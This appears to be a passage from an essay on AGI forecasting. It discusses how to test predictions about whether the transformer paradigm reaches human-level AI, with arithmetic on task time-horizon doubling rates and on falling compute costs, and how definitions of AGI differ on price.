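Two long-range predictions in Taylor's collection show how easily a hybrid could leave it unclear who was right. Sutton doubted in 2025 that large language models would be at the leading edge of AI for more than a decade. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief, expected that even in 2035 there would be no new trends beyond transformer language models, larger-scale pretraining, reasoning and more kinds of input. If the leading system were a language model with nightly updates, Sutton could cite the updates as support for his prediction, and McGrew could cite the rest of the system for his. To make their predictions testable, Sutton and McGrew would have to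 say now whether a language model that keeps learning still counts as a language model.

### Unable, late or too expensive

A slowdown in the growth of time horizons could mean that the current paradigm cannot reach human level, or only that it will take longer. If horizons doubled every 13 months from 27 hours in November 2026, they would still reach 2,000 hours, a working year, around August 2033. If computing also kept tripling each year, this slowdown would cross the threshold in the table and make many forecasts wrong, but it would not show that the paradigm cannot reach human level.

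The horizon would reach a ceiling only if its growth rate kept falling. It now doubles about 3.3 times a year. If that rate held for the next year and then halved every year, the total would never exceed 6.7 doublings, and the horizon would level off at about 2,700 hours. If the rate instead fell by two-thirds every year, the total would stay below five doublings, and the horizon would never pass 864 hours, which is less than half a working year. The two cases would look much the same for the first year or so, so we couldn't tell from a single disappointing year whether the ceiling was low or high.

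Showing that the current paradigm can't reach human-level AGI would take more specific evidence than slow progress. The most convincing evidence would be several developers getting stuck at the same level on an important ability, such as building expertise over months, even as each added computation, data and training time, while a different design trained on the same data surpassed that level. If the rival design merely matched that level with a hundredth of the computation, it would show only that the current paradigm used computation inefficiently.

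High initial cost is also a weaker objection than it seems, because prices can fall quickly. Suppose the first system to match human ability costs 1,000 times what people are paid for the same work. If the price of a given ability kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated, the system's cost would fall to the level of human pay in about 2.7 years. With a threefold annual fall, it would take 6.3 years. Whether the system counted as AGI in the meantime depends on the definition. In Taylor's collection, the researcher Andrew Critch requires AGI to be cheaper than the people it replaces, whereas OpenAI's charter doesn't mention price.

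If a much cheaper rival design appeared, developers would probably switch to it long before anyone had pushed the current one to its limit. Nobody would then have much reason to pay to test whether the current paradigm could have reached human level by itself.
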